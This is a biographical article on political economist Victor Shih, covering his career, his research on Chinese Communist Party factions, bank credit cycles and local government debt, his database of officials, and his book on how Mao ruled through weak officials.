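# Victor Shih: his research on Chinese elite politics and finance, and his views on AI in China

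## Career, and the Chinese institutions he studies

Victor Shih is a political economist at the University of California San Diego. He studies how the leaders of the Chinese Communist Party win and keep power, and how their struggles affect China's banks, public debt and economic policy. For most of his career his audience was other China scholars, investors and officials in Washington. People who follow artificial intelligence became interested in his work later, because the Party's top leaders set China's priorities for AI and steer state money toward them, and Shih has spent more than two decades working out how those leaders behave. In *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*, an interview from May 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Shih that he wanted to talk to him because Shih knew both the elite politics and the financial system. (AGI is artificial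 general intelligence, AI able to do most intellectual work that people do.) Shih is not an AI researcher. The publications on his university profile, UC San Diego's *Victor Shih*, include only one title about AI, a 2021 book chapter on supply chains.

### Education and posts

Shih grew up in Hong Kong and moved to the United States at 12, according to Clark's university news release, *Victor Shih Appointed as New Director of UC San Diego's 21st Century*. He earned a bachelor's degree in East Asian studies, with a minor in economics, from George Washington University in 1997 and a PhD in government from Harvard in 2003. His doctoral research was on the reform of China's banks, and much of his later work grew out of that subject. Shih's *Curriculum Vitae* (2016) lists a lecture on banking reform that he gave in Chinese at an agricultural university in Fujian in June 2001, and conference papers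 from 2002 on the political obstacles to turning state banks into commercial ones.

Northwestern University hired him as an assistant professor in September 2003 and promoted him to associate professor in June 2010. In those years he published his first book, *Factions and Finance in China* (2008), and began to warn about local government debt. He also wrote opinion pieces for the Asian edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, spoke at a JP Morgan lunch for investors in Hong Kong in March 2008, and testified in September 2009 before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

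At some point he also worked as a principal at the Carlyle Group, an American investment firm. The commission's later biography, USCC's *Victor Shih*, places the job in Carlyle's hedge fund arm in New York. According to a notice to staff from UC San Diego (2023), he worked in the global market strategy group, where he analysed China's banks, property sector, and macroeconomic and exchange-rate policies. These were largely the subjects he already studied as a scholar. The dates are unclear because the university's biographies give none, and his CV of July 2016 omits Carlyle and shows academic posts without a gap from 2003 onward.

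He moved to UC San Diego in July 2012, to what is now its School of Global Policy and Strategy. In 2019 the school named him to the Ho Miu Lam Chair in China and Pacific Relations, which Marion and Kwan So had endowed in 2007. Susan Shirk, a China specialist and former State Department official, was the first to hold it. Shih told GPS News, in *Through knowledge we gain understanding*, that the chair would let him hire research assistants and spend his summers on research. At San Diego he has built a database of Chinese officials' careers and published a second monograph, *Coalitions of the Weak* (2022). His CV lists a grant from the US Army Research Office for 2012 to 2015, and the 21st Century China Center names the Carnegie Corporation, the Henry Luce Foundation and the Smith Richardson Foundation as funders of his projects.

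On July 1, 2023, Shih succeeded Shirk as director of that center, the university's institute for research on China. Margaret Roberts, a political scientist who works on information control and digital politics, succeeded him on July 1, 2026, according to UC San Diego Today's *Margaret Roberts Named Director of UC San Diego’s 21st Century China Center*. Shih remains a member of the center and, according to the same announcement, became head of the school's master's program in Chinese economic and political affairs, where students learn to study the Chinese government with statistics. On July 9, 2026, he gave a talk for the National Committee on US-China Relations about how the US and Chinese governments had come to see their relationship after the Trump–Xi meeting in May (NCUSCR, 2026).

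### The 21st Century China Center

Shirk founded the center in 2011. It funds and organises research on China and US-China relations, on subjects from leadership politics to climate and technology. It also holds lectures and conferences, publishes policy studies, and brings scholars together with officials and business people from both countries. When Shih took over, he told Clark (2023), in *Foreign Relations*, that politicians and pundits have an incentive to sensationalise US-China relations. He said the center's job is to bring facts and careful research into the discussion so that policymakers can talk about the relationship without exaggeration. He also said the center doesn't restrict what the scholars it funds may study.

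Its recent work includes a report on Chinese investment in the United States. Kiderra and Guang announced it on September 16, 2026, in *UC San Diego Report Proposes ‘Selective Openness’ to Chinese Investment in U.S*. The report starts from the premise that China now leads in batteries and other industries where American firms could learn from Chinese ones, so keeping out all Chinese money has drawbacks too. It recommends that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, the federal body that reviews foreign investments for security risks, also weigh economic benefits. Reviewers would then prohibit some investments, allow others under enforceable conditions, and encourage those that serve American interests. Five accompanying studies apply this approach to hard cases, including humanoid robots and data protection.

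A working group of 18 experts under Peter Cowhey, a former dean of the school, wrote the report, so its position should not be attributed to Shih. The group met seven times between October 2025 and June 2026, while Shih was still director, but Kiderra and Guang quote Cowhey, Shirk and Roberts about it and do not mention him. His own statements on related questions are more modest. In the 2023 interview with Clark, he called many of the first Trump administration's tariffs unnecessary and hoped that both countries would keep their restrictions on technology within clearly defined limits.

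The same caution applies to the center's conferences. UC San Diego Today's *What's Changing in the U.S.-China Relationship?* (2026) summarises a forum that more than 80 people attended that August. One takeaway was that competition over AI now depends as much on adoption and each society's ability to absorb disruption as on having the best models. Participants spoke on condition that nobody would attribute remarks to them, and the organisers presented the takeaways as a synthesis of the debate, not as an institutional position.

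### How the Party is built

The Communist Party governs China through a hierarchy that runs alongside the state's own. A province has both a governor and a Party secretary, and the Party secretary is more powerful. Likewise, a city's Party secretary is more powerful than its mayor. In his interview with Patel, Shih gives the example of a building project, where the local Party secretary is the boss of most of the regulators who might object and so can overrule them all at once.

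Under the formal rules, a national Party congress meets every five years and chooses the Central Committee, whose few hundred full and alternate members include ministers, provincial leaders and generals. The Central Committee then elects China's top leaders from among its members. It chooses a Politburo of about two dozen people and the Politburo's Standing Committee, the seven who rank highest. Xi Jinping has led the Party as general secretary since 2012. In practice, senior leaders settle the names before these votes and the votes confirm the result, which is why scholars care so much about who is allied with whom.

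Many Politburo members have run provinces, but Shih also points to a group of engineers who trained at some of China's best universities and rose through the military industries. He doubts that this training predicts much about how well they govern. Chinese students choose early between the sciences and other subjects, so an official with a doctorate in nuclear engineering may never have taken a class on supply and demand. He thinks everyone at the top needs political skill, and that it is hard to tell in advance which young officials have it.

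He makes an exception for the princelings, the children of senior officials, who could learn the craft from their parents. They also have influence that others want to buy. Shih cites James Kung's finding that local officials who sold land cheaply to princelings improved their own chances of promotion. Princelings are not necessarily political allies, however. Xi and his rival Bo Xilai, who is now serving a life sentence, are both princelings.

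For that, scholars use the idea of a faction, which is a network of officials who are tied to a patron by personal connections and trade loyalty for protection and promotion. Shih's account of Xi's career shows how such ties form. As an official in Fujian province in the late 1980s and early 1990s, Xi spent far more time with military officers than most local officials would. He built a dormitory for them and joined an anti-aircraft regiment. By the time he was about to become general secretary, many of these officers were generals in charge of important units. Once in power, he promoted some of them, and more recently he has purged some too. Old ties to a patron are therefore better evidence of how an official rose than of whether that official is safe today.

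Much of China's policymaking happens in leading small groups, Party committees that each direct policy in one area across all the ministries involved. Some are called commissions. Patel noted that Xi has made these groups meet more often, and Shih thinks this changed how China makes decisions. He argues that the members of the Standing Committee were notionally equals, so they could argue over policy together and sometimes overturned the general secretary's position. But the head of a leading small group must be its most senior member. When Xi is the head, perhaps one other member, such as the premier, has anything like his formal standing. The rest are vice premiers, ministers and governors, and none of them will debate a policy with him.

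The arrangement gives Xi a heavy workload. Shih says Xi receives a briefing book of policy options before each meeting and has to choose among them, and his choice in effect becomes law. Shih estimates that Xi and his colleagues spend about 270 days a year in policy meetings. Politburo members used to have some autonomy over their own fields, but now a member who stalls on something Xi wants risks being purged.

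Experts reach China's leaders through many channels, and Shih thinks the leaders take them more seriously than American politicians sometimes do. But he argues that the Party's power comes first when it conflicts with expert advice, and he gives COVID-19 vaccines as an example. He says Chinese experts told the leadership that the American mRNA vaccines were better, but the government still allowed only domestic ones, to help its own drug companies. He cites his own research, and in 2023 he and Patrick Chester published an article on how state media misinformed different audiences about Western vaccines. Media coverage is good evidence of what propaganda officials did, but weaker evidence of what the experts had said in private or why the leaders overruled them.

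### Working around secrecy

Researchers throughout the field face this gap between what the Party does in public and what its leaders say to each other. The Politburo publishes notices of its meetings but no minutes or votes. Because the Party forbids factions, nobody publishes a list of their members. Shih's CV includes a 2010 talk on the scarcity of information under autocracy and a 2015 article on the trade-offs of doing research in such countries.

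Asking insiders helps a little. Patel wondered whether the Politburo's study sessions, where academics lecture to the leaders, were just for show, since the official announcements contain so little. Shih had asked people who had given the lectures. They told him the leaders know the main remarks in advance, but the questions afterwards are unscripted and rather frightening for the speaker. Few people can give such accounts, though, and an outsider has little means of checking them.

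Shih mostly works from indirect evidence, the traces that political power leaves in records other people can also examine. He uses three kinds. The first is financial, and includes bank loans, government budgets and debts. If patrons look after their followers, some of the money should go where the followers are. As early as 2004, he published an article on personal networks and the distribution of bank loans. But a province may also get loans because it has good projects or because it is poor, and a researcher has to separate those reasons from the political one.

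Shih also uses officials' biographies and Party archives. The Party publishes where its senior people were born, studied and worked, and Shih's database collects these details for Central Committee members, provincial officials and military leaders as far back as 1921. With enough careers recorded, researchers can test whether officials who once worked under a future leader rise faster than similar officials who did not. However, the database records a tie between people who worked together even if they disliked each other.

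The last is what leaders say in official speeches and whom they appoint to which posts. Patel complained that the speeches never contain anything specific. Shih answered that they can be quite revealing to someone who has read thousands of them and so notices when the wording changes. This is the hardest of the three for anyone else to check, because it depends so much on the reader's judgment, and Shih relies on it for most of what he has said about AI in China.

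## Evidence from banking and public finance

In his first book, *Factions and Finance in China*, Shih argues that a single political contest produced two outcomes in China's reform era, which began in 1978. Inflation rose sharply several times but never became hyperinflation, even though the Party could tell the banks to lend whenever it liked. Those banks also built up bad loans worth around 50% of GDP by 2001.

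### How factions drive the credit cycle

China has no settled rules for succession, so its top leaders always face threats and build factions to protect themselves. Generalists have broad followings, mostly in the provinces, while technocrats have narrower ones in the central economic bureaucracy.

Provincial officials compete for promotion partly on growth, and the fastest way for them to raise growth is to borrow from state banks and build things. A generalist who wants to keep their support therefore lets the provinces control lending. Each official then gains by borrowing as much as possible, whatever the others do, while the whole country bears the inflation. Shih calls this a prisoner's dilemma because everyone would be better off if all the officials borrowed less.

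When inflation gets dangerous, the leading generalist hands credit policy to the technocrats, who will restrict every province regardless of its patron. Doing nothing would risk an economic collapse, and cutting off his own followers might drive them away while his rivals' provinces went on spending. The technocrats want the job because their careers depend on big central projects, such as the Three Gorges Dam, that need money concentrated in Beijing. He can trust them with it, up to a point, because their following is too narrow for them to take over the Party. Local officials know that the technocrats have the power and the motive to enforce austerity, so they expect lower inflation, and that expectation helps bring inflation down. Once prices settle, the generalist gives the provinces back control of credit and the cycle restarts.

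But neither side wants to give up control of the banks, because generalists use loans to reward followers and technocrats use them to build a record of achievement. Both therefore veto or dilute serious reform, so the bad loans remain each time inflation comes down.

The cycle of 1992 to 1996 fits this sequence fairly well. Deng Xiaoping, then China's most powerful leader, toured the south in early 1992 to call for faster growth, and the provinces went on an investment spree. Official consumer price inflation rose from 6.4% in 1992 to 14.7% in 1993. In mid-1993 Zhu Rongji, a vice premier and the leading technocrat, also became governor of the central bank. He called in unauthorised loans and restricted new ones. Inflation still climbed to 24.1% in 1994 before it fell to 17.1% in 1995 and 8.3% in 1996.

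Credit affects prices slowly, so the delay does not refute Shih, but it makes it harder to show that Zhu's takeover ended the inflation, since other things were moving prices too. Shih notes that the economist Barry Naughton blamed the inflation of the early 1980s on farm prices rather than money. He also says that his theory cannot predict when control will change hands, because leaders' health, bargains between them and corruption cases affect the timing.

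### The book's evidence and its reviewers

Shih interviewed about seventy officials and bankers, all of them anonymous. One managed a company that recovered bad loans for the state. He met Zhu's quota for reducing these loans by quickly selling the collateral, and left the loans without collateral to his successor. He treated Shih and six friends to shark fin and French wine, and told Shih not to worry about the bill because the Ministry of Finance covered the company's expenses separately. When the ministry ran short, it could turn to the banks for money, which would add to the bad loans.

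In the statistical chapter, Shih examines provinces' loan-to-deposit ratios from 1978 to 2004, meaning how much banks in a province lent for each yuan they took in. He tests whether provinces with ties to top leaders had higher ratios, with and without controls for other characteristics of the provinces. At the national level, he tests whether past inflation predicts later lending and inflation, as a cycle would require. The provincial results are hard to interpret because leaders may send trusted people to places where they already plan to invest. The national tests are limited because China had only a handful of cycles, fewer, Shih jokes, than the explanations scholars had already published.

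Bradley Gardner made a similar complaint in a review that Shih (2008) reposted on his blog. Gardner found the thesis convincing and the evidence for past cycles overwhelming, but thought the period too short to justify Shih's pessimism about reform. Shih expected President Hu Jintao and Premier Wen Jiabao to fall out over credit as earlier pairs of leaders had, but Gardner saw reasons for them to keep cooperating. Rick Carew, in a *Far Eastern Economic Review* notice quoted on a page about the book, preferred the narrative of elite struggles to the statistical model.

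Shih had written that high inflation or an economic crisis would push leaders to hand control of credit to technocrats, who would tighten it. But when the global crisis hit in 2008, within a year of the theory's publication, exports collapsed, inflation was not the problem, and Beijing told the banks to lend. The theory seems to fit inflationary crises better than crises in general. Shih's prediction that officials would keep using the banks for their own ends was much more accurate.

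### Counting local debt in 2010

Beijing announced a 4 trillion yuan stimulus in late 2008, and local governments proposed another 20 trillion of investment that they could not afford. The rules barred them from borrowing, so they borrowed through financing vehicles, which are companies that a local government owns and usually gives land to use as collateral for bank loans. China had more than 8,000 of these companies.

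Staff of the research firm GaveKal Dragonomics visited one borrower, the farming county of Shizhu. The county owed about 870 million yuan, most of it through two financing vehicles, and was free to spend only about 90 million a year. It could pay the interest of around 50 million but could not repay the principal.

Shih did not trust the official totals, so he made his own estimate in *Big rock-candy mountain* (Shih 2010). Fewer than 5% of the vehicles had issued stocks or bonds and therefore had to publish accounts. For the rest, he searched the internet and found more than 700 announcements in which a bank promised a local government a line of credit. If an announcement named a vehicle or an infrastructure project, he counted the whole amount. About half named no recipient, and for those he counted a third of the amount. He assumed that local governments had drawn the credit lines opened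 before January 2008, and he treated later ones as future debt. Including the vehicles' bonds, he estimated that they owed 11.4 trillion yuan at the end of 2009, or 34% of GDP. If they also drew all the later lines, they would owe 24.2 trillion yuan by the end of 2012.

The method could overestimate borrowing because promised credit is not always lent. The one-third share is also an assumption, although Shih thought the true share was nearer half. The method could also underestimate borrowing, since he missed unannounced agreements and his cutoff excluded money drawn in 2009 from credit lines opened at the height of the boom.

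Regulators put the vehicles' bank debt much lower, at 5 to 6 trillion yuan, according to the World Bank's *China's local government debt*. Shih (2010), in *A Reply to my Critics on Local Debt*, answered that the fifty or so largest vehicles alone owed more than 2 trillion. The regulators' figure would leave the other 8,000 owing about 500 million each, which he found implausible. He conceded that most of the future debt would be incurred later than he had first said, and he largely agreed with the investment banks that China could avoid a financial crisis. Within months the government raised its estimate to 7.8 trillion, according to a newspaper editorial that China Digital Times quoted.

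The first national audit, published in June 2011, found that local governments owed 10.7 trillion yuan at the end of 2010, or 27% of GDP, according to Reuters' *China audits local government finances in debt clean-up* (2011). It attributed only 4.97 trillion of this to financing vehicles, less than half of the 11.4 trillion that Shih had estimated for a year earlier. The central bank put the vehicles' debt at 14.4 trillion. Shih added the audit's 5.7 trillion of other local debt to that and got about 20 trillion, as RANE's *Beijing downplays its debt problem* (2011) reports. Official figures continued to differ, and the bank regulator's 2013 count of loans to vehicles was over 2 trillion higher than the auditors', the MIT Center for Finance and Policy notes.

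Shih's projection for 2012 was too high. A second audit found that local debt of all kinds totaled 17.9 trillion yuan in June 2013, according to DW's *China local debt soars* (2013). Shih's later work with Jonathan Elkobi cites an estimate that vehicle debt was 37% of GDP in 2012, compared with the 51% he had projected. However, he had assumed that the vehicles would draw on every credit line in full and that Beijing would not clamp down.

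| Source of figure | Date of debt | What it covers | Trillion yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shih | End of 2009 | Financing vehicles | 11.4 |
| Bank regulator, via World Bank | End of 2009 | Vehicles' bank loans | 5–6 |
| National audit, via Reuters | End of 2010 | Financing vehicles | 4.97 |
| National audit, via Reuters | End of 2010 | All local debt | 10.7 |
| Central bank, via RANE | End of 2010 | Financing vehicles | 14.4 |
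| National audit, via DW | June 2013 | All local debt | 17.9 |

Shih was "one of the first to warn" about China's local government debt, as the *New York Times* put it in a 2011 article quoted by the China Speakers Bureau. UC San Diego's 21st Century China Center calls him "the first analyst to identify the risk of massive local government debt", but his own article reports that a Finance Ministry researcher warned in early 2009 that the vehicles owed over 4 trillion yuan. Shih gave a talk on the danger in São Paulo that December, with slides titled *The Looming Local Debt Problem in China* (2009), and published his first estimate in February 2010. *Looming Problem of Local Debt in China* (Shih 2010) says that Premier Wen had by then ordered a second audit because the first had found so many problems with the data. Shih's main contribution was an independent estimate of the total debt, with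 a method that critics could argue about.

### From 11 trillion yuan to 200% of GDP

*Local Government Debt Dynamics in China* (Shih and Elkobi 2023) used better data than Shih's earlier work, covering 55,325 bonds from local governments and their financing vehicles. The bonds alone came to over 50 trillion yuan. Bank loans and other credit, extrapolated from other people's estimates, probably brought the total to 90 to 110 trillion yuan, or 75 to 91% of GDP. Since 2015 Beijing had let provinces issue official bonds to replace the vehicles' costlier debt. Somewhat to their surprise, Shih and Elkobi found that this slowed but did not stop the growth of vehicle debt.

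In May 2025 Shih gave Patel a much higher estimate for local debt, 120 to 140% of GDP, and said total government debt was approaching 200%. He didn't explain his method. He put central debt at 60 to 70% of GDP, but he and Elkobi had earlier put it at just over 20%. The Finance Ministry's figure for all levels of government at the end of 2024, including the hidden local debt it recognises, was about 69%. Shih appears to have added local debt to a national total that already included it. Central debt alone was about 26%, so even with his local estimate the total would be roughly 145 to 165%. The International Monetary Fund's broad measure, which includes much of the vehicles' borrowing, was around 120%.

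In Patel's *Why China's manufacturing economy is dominating*, Arthur Kroeber, a founder of GaveKal Dragonomics, puts government debt lower still, at probably under 100% of GDP. He suspects that the larger estimates count the same loan at several levels as it passes from one entity to the next. David Daokui Li, an economist at Tsinghua University, describes a similar process, in which local governments' companies borrow money and then use it to raise more for their subsidiaries. Yet Li's team put local debt in 2020 at 50% above World Bank and IMF estimates, according to Pekingnology's *China's local govt debt in 2020 was 50% higher than WB, IMF*.

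Kroeber also points out that China's public and private debt together is about 300% of GDP. If the government owed 200%, companies and households would owe only 100%, which he finds hard to believe. His objection is weaker against the corrected total for government debt, which would leave companies and households owing 135 to 155%.

Shih and Kroeber disagree less about the debt's consequences than about its size. Kroeber says that borrowing against land was a sensible way to build infrastructure until 2008, when commercial banks began lending too, with looser standards. He calls the debt serious and a drag on growth, but China owes it in its own currency, and he thinks stronger consumer demand and a little inflation could shrink the burden over a decade or two. Shih would rather cut military spending and industrial subsidies and use the savings for welfare and repayment, though he is sure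 that Beijing won't.

### Financial repression and waste

Shih attributes the debt's continued growth to financial repression, in which the state holds deposit rates low and restricts capital outflows so that savers fund its priorities cheaply. Deposits paid about 1% when he spoke to Patel. Savers who might prefer to invest in Silicon Valley can't legally send much money abroad. (He gave the limit as $20,000 a year; the official allowance is $50,000.) Their money stays in state banks, which lend it where the Party wants. Shih favours welfare spending over raising deposit rates because higher rates would mostly help the richest 10 to 20% of households, who hold most of the savings.

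He presented a statistical test of the idea at Stanford in October 2025. In most developing countries, lenders charge governments more as their debts rise. According to the abstract in SCCEI's *Hamilton's Nightmare* (2025), this doesn't happen in China. When local debts mature, local governments issue more debt with Beijing's approval, however much they already owe. Beijing also lets them borrow more after major floods, which make a good test because officials can't choose when they happen. Another possible explanation for the flat interest costs is that investors believe Beijing will always pay.

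Shih thinks cheap money and corruption together led to overbuilding. He has also studied promotions directly, and he puts more weight on kickbacks than on some scholars' argument that officials build because Beijing promotes those who deliver growth. In his made-up example, a city spends $1 billion on light rail, the contractors pay the local leader $100 million, and the leader passes $50 million to a superior who can help with a promotion. He thinks the first high-speed line from Beijing to Shanghai was worth building, but returns fell quickly after that, and some newer lines serve cities that are losing people.

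Shih sees similar waste in industrial policy. A bank considering a loan to a chip or robotics firm asks experts at the industry ministry whether the technology is real, and nobody in the chain loses their own money if the firm fails. Shih says that dozens of ministry officials went to jail over bogus semiconductor projects, and guesses that there may be more than a dozen failures for every success. He adds that some of the famous successes, such as the carmaker BYD, began mainly with private money. Kroeber agrees that BYD is basically private but says years of subsidies helped it. Kroeber also accepts that the system wastes money, but doubts that China would have grown faster with a more careful one, given that its economy grew at about 10% a year for two decades.

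### Capital flight and the economy in 2040

All of this depends on keeping savings in the country, and Shih thinks China's capital controls could fail if Xi died suddenly. Today an official who took a bribe to approve a fake billion-dollar invoice would expect to be in jail within a week, but might take the risk if nobody seemed to be in charge in Beijing. Shih told Patel that China's foreign reserves, about $3 trillion, are less than 5% of its money supply, so they would run out if people moved even 10% of their assets abroad.

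His percentage is too low, but his conclusion still holds. In April 2025, China's official figure for broad money, which is mostly cash and bank deposits, was about 325 trillion yuan, or $45 trillion at 7.2 yuan to the dollar. Foreign exchange reserves were about $3.3 trillion, or 7% of that. A tenth of broad money would be $4.5 trillion, over $1 trillion more than the reserves.

This calculation assumes that the central bank would sell dollars to everyone at the same price. It could instead let the yuan fall, which would make moving money abroad more expensive, and exporters would keep earning new dollars. Shih also accepts that Beijing could stop the outflow as long as officials still feared punishment. The calculation shows how much China depends on its capital controls, but not whether officials would stop enforcing them after a week or two of confusion among top leaders.

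Patel also asked how big China's economy would be in 2040 if AI made no difference. Shih said 1 to 1.2 times the size of America's. He expects growth to slow because debt rules out a large consumer stimulus and other countries will resist buying ever more Chinese goods. Patel called this bearish, since China's economy is already larger than America's after adjusting for China's lower prices. Shih distrusts that adjustment and puts China's economy at about 70% of America's now. From that starting point, his forecast is rather optimistic. China would have to outgrow the United States by about 2.4 percentage points a year for 15 years to catch up, and by 3.7 points to reach 1.2 times its size. If America grew at 2% a year, China would need to grow at between 4.4% and 5.7%, which is hard to reconcile with the slowdown he describes unless the yuan also rose against the dollar.

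## Evidence from officials' biographies and Party archives

Loan and debt figures show which provinces got money, but to test whether patrons look after their followers, Shih also needed to know who had worked with whom. By 2008 he, Wei Shan and Mingxing Liu had assembled biographies of Central Committee members from the Party's first sixteen congresses. He has since added to the collection and used it for his statistical studies of promotion and part of his second book.

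### The database of officials

*CCP Elites Data Catalog* (Shih, Lee and Meyer, 2021) lists every full and alternate member of the Central Committee from the Party's founding to the committee chosen in 2012, and everyone who has sat since 1976 on a provincial standing committee, the small group that runs a province. It records each person's background, any past purge, and every post since 1949. Its roughly 15,000 job codes go down to county departments, so a computer can find two officials who served in the same office at the same time.

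According to the project page *CCP Elite Database*, the database covers 4,563 officials, and a script collects their biographies from online encyclopedias, newspapers, blogs and government websites. The script gets over 90% of demographic details right but finds only about 80% of career details, so the researchers check the entries by hand. If they still miss a job, the data could omit a tie between two officials.

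Outsiders need permission to use the full data, but anyone can explore part of it on a public website. *The Makeup of the CCP Elite (Updated)*, by Shih and Yang, describes a 2022 version with more than 2,000 officials who served between 1997 and 2021. Visitors can filter the officials by rank, age group and university, and see charts of their birthplaces, schools and main jobs. Despite talk of a Tsinghua dynasty, only 19 of the 1,021 officials in the most recent group had been undergraduates at Tsinghua, where Xi studied. Close to 40% of the group came from five provinces where the Communists had wartime bases, while 13 people came from Guangdong, a rich province that had no major base.

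The share of women had risen only from 7.8% to 8.4% over two decades, and Shih and Yang expected the Politburo to keep having one woman at a time, perhaps until 2032. Even that forecast was too optimistic, because the Politburo chosen in October 2022 had no women.

### Promotion and economic growth

In his best-known use of this material, Shih tested a popular explanation for China's boom. According to this theory, Beijing let local officials run their own economies and promoted those with the highest growth rates, so officials competed to deliver growth. If the theory is right, officials who ran fast-growing provinces should have risen higher in the Party than those who ran slow-growing ones.

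Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012), in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, checked this for the Central Committees chosen from 1982 to 2002. The Party publishes only part of the ranking. It lists alternate members in order of the votes they received, but for most full members, outsiders know only that they rank above all the alternates and below the Politburo. The researchers used a Bayesian statistical method to estimate which traits go with a higher rank, given every order that the published information allows. This let them use differences in rank that a simple count of promotions would ignore, such as the one between the first alternate and the hundredth.

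They found no evidence at any of these congresses that strong growth earned an official a higher rank. Factional ties to top leaders, education and the revenue an official's province collected mattered substantially. They concluded that promotions served the immediate needs of the regime and its leaders. A leader can spend tax revenue and call on a follower's support right away, whereas the benefits of growth are spread across the whole country.

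The 2012 result weakens the claim in Shih's first book that provincial officials borrow so heavily partly because growth helps their careers. The incentive may still work at lower levels of government, where Shih and his co-author Jonghyuk Lee later noted more robust evidence linking growth to an official's position. Officials also have other reasons to build, including the kickbacks that Shih emphasises.

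Ruixue Jia and two colleagues reported that economic growth and connections complemented each other in provincial leaders' promotions. In *Social Ties and the Selection of China's Political Elite*, Fisman, Shi and colleagues (2019) found no effect of performance on selection to the Politburo, whether or not candidates had connections, but provincial leaders made up only about a fifth of their sample.

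### What a shared workplace proves

The finding about factions is more open to dispute than the one about growth, because nobody can observe a faction directly. In the 2012 study, a shared hometown, college or workplace could count as a tie to a leader. But people from the same city may never have met, and the Party may have put colleagues in the same office because it already thought highly of both. Fisman and colleagues give Xi as an example. The Politburo made him Party secretary of Shanghai in March 2007, and he joined the Standing Committee seven months later. It had sent him to Shanghai with a possible promotion in mind, so counting his Shanghai connections as a cause of his rise would reverse cause and effect.

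Fisman and colleagues tried to correct for this problem in data on 1,273 Politburo candidates since the 1950s. Comparing candidates with and without ties to Politburo members can mislead, because Tsinghua graduates, for instance, may do well thanks to their ability. The researchers therefore compared candidates from the same city, college or workplace, at times when that group had someone on the Politburo and at times when it didn't. The apparent advantage of a tie disappeared or reversed.

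| Tie to a sitting Politburo member | Simple difference in chance of selection | Difference within the same group |
|---|---|---|
| Hometown | +1.1 points | −5.1 points |
| College | +2.0 points | −9.3 points |
| Workplace | +5.5 points | About zero |

These penalties are large, since candidates without a tie had only a 10 to 12% chance of selection in the groups compared. Part of the penalty could come from the method. When a city's best candidate joins the Politburo, the remaining candidates gain a tie and are weaker on average. Fisman and colleagues therefore repeated the test on first-time candidates only and found a somewhat smaller penalty. It came mostly from ties to junior Politburo members, which suggests to them that people from the same group block potential rivals.

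None of this quite refutes Shih, whose theory concerns ties to a particular patron. Fisman and colleagues counted a tie to anyone on the Politburo, and by that measure 56% of candidates had a workplace tie, far too many for it to identify a faction. Comparing people within the same workplace may also hide real patronage, if patrons help their followers by getting them into the best offices. But Fisman and colleagues also counted only ties to the general secretary, and that advantage disappeared too once they compared people from the same workplace. Francois, Trebbi and Xiao, in *Factions in Nondemocracies*, do find that belonging to a faction brings a substantial advantage in promotions, along with a pattern of balancing between factions. Connected officials clearly rise more often than others, but it is much less certain how much of that they owe to their connections.

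### When a patron leaves

In *Are Factions Self-Enforcing Contracts*, Shih and Lee asked what happens to followers when they lose a patron. They used a stricter definition of a tie, which required two officials to have served in the same work unit, no more than two ranks apart, before the senior one reached the Politburo. They studied only alternate members of the Central Committee, who have no vote on the top leadership and so were unlikely to have caused a patron's fall by failing to support him. Alternates also had a lot to gain or lose, since more than a third became full members at the next congress and more than a third lost their seats.

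In a draft of the study, Shih and Lee estimated that a patron's promotion to the Standing Committee raised a younger alternate's chance of promotion by about 25 percentage points. A patron's departure lowered that chance by about the same amount and raised the chance of losing the seat by slightly less. The effects on losing a seat became very uncertain when they controlled for which patron each alternate had. They later estimated the effects on promotion at 20 to 35 points, depending on the controls, and the added risk of losing the seat after a patron retired at 10 to 15 points.

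Li Zhanshu's career shows how a rising patron can help an official advance. In the early 1980s he and Xi ran neighbouring counties in Hebei province. In 2007 Li was a 57-year-old vice governor who could expect to retire within a few years. Xi joined the Standing Committee that October. Li then won repeated promotions, and ten years later he was also on the Standing Committee.

Shih and Lee argue that this solves a problem for patrons, who can't tell which of their followers are sincere. Even an insincere follower has a reason to defend his patron if he expects to suffer when the patron leaves. But that reason is not always strong enough. Before the arrest of Zhou Yongkang, the former head of internal security, several of his supposed followers gave the authorities evidence against him. Once a patron looks certain to lose, a follower may be safest changing sides early. A patron's most capable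 followers may also be able to replace him, and Shih's second book starts from this danger.

### How Mao came to prefer weak officials

In *Coalitions of the Weak* (2022), Shih uses data analysis and thousands of historical documents to explain how Mao Zedong kept power in his last years. He argues that a dictator can't easily tell who is plotting against him or how many people would join in, and by the time an open fight settles the matter it may be too late. The dictator can promote people who have been loyal before, but a loyal lieutenant with a large following is still dangerous. It is safer to promote someone too weak to win a fight. Shih defines a weak official as either a junior one with few connections or a senior one who made a grave mistake in the past and remains vulnerable to accusations about it.

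Mao first ruled through what Shih calls a coalition of the strong. Its members had commanded the Communists' scattered bases during the wars of the 1930s and 1940s and built up loyal followings there, and they brought these networks with them when they became national leaders in the 1950s. Mao controlled them by playing them against each other. In 1958 he began the Great Leap Forward, an attempt to industrialise rapidly, which caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people. Shih told The Diplomat (*China's Political Coalitions of the Weak*, 2022) that senior leaders such as Liu Shaoqi and Peng Zhen then began to criticise Mao openly. Mao could no longer count on dividing them, so he purged the veterans in large numbers during the Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966.

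Mao needed people to replace them. He drew some from a group of radical writers and ideologues with little experience of government, whom Shih calls "scribblers," according to The China Project's *Victor Shih on 'coalitions of the weak' and how China is ruled*. Others came from the Fourth Front Army. Its political leader, Zhang Guotao, had broken with Mao in 1935 during the Long March, the Communists' retreat across China, and later defected to the Nationalists. Decades later, Mao could still accuse the army's veterans of trying to split the Party.

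Xu Xiangqian, who had commanded that army, is an example. He had more military prestige than almost anyone in China and became one of its ten marshals in 1955, but his years with Zhang remained on his record. In early 1967, veterans who had survived the first purges attacked the Red Guard movement at a meeting in Beijing. In an interview with China Leadership Monitor, *CLM Insights Interview with Victor C. Shih* (2022), Shih says Mao had wanted to keep several of these men, but after the meeting he purged even those he liked. Xu was the exception, because Mao needed a senior figure from the Fourth Front Army to balance Lin Biao, the defence minister. Xu lost his post overseeing the Cultural Revolution in the army but kept his seat on the Central Committee in 1969.

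By then Lin was Mao's chosen successor and had considerable control over the military. In the chapter *Realizing the Coalition of the Weak*, Shih argues that this arrangement was very unstable because each man had reason to strike first. Mao had the advantage because he had a replacement ready. He could demand that Lin criticise himself, and threaten to give Lin's followers' jobs to Fourth Front Army veterans if Lin refused. Lin fled on September 13, 1971, and died when his plane crashed in Mongolia. Mao then carried out the threat. Shih dates the full coalition of the weak from this point. The Politburo now consisted of former Red Guards and other newcomers, tainted veterans, and a few old leaders with little formal power. Mao's health and mind were failing, but nobody was able to challenge him.

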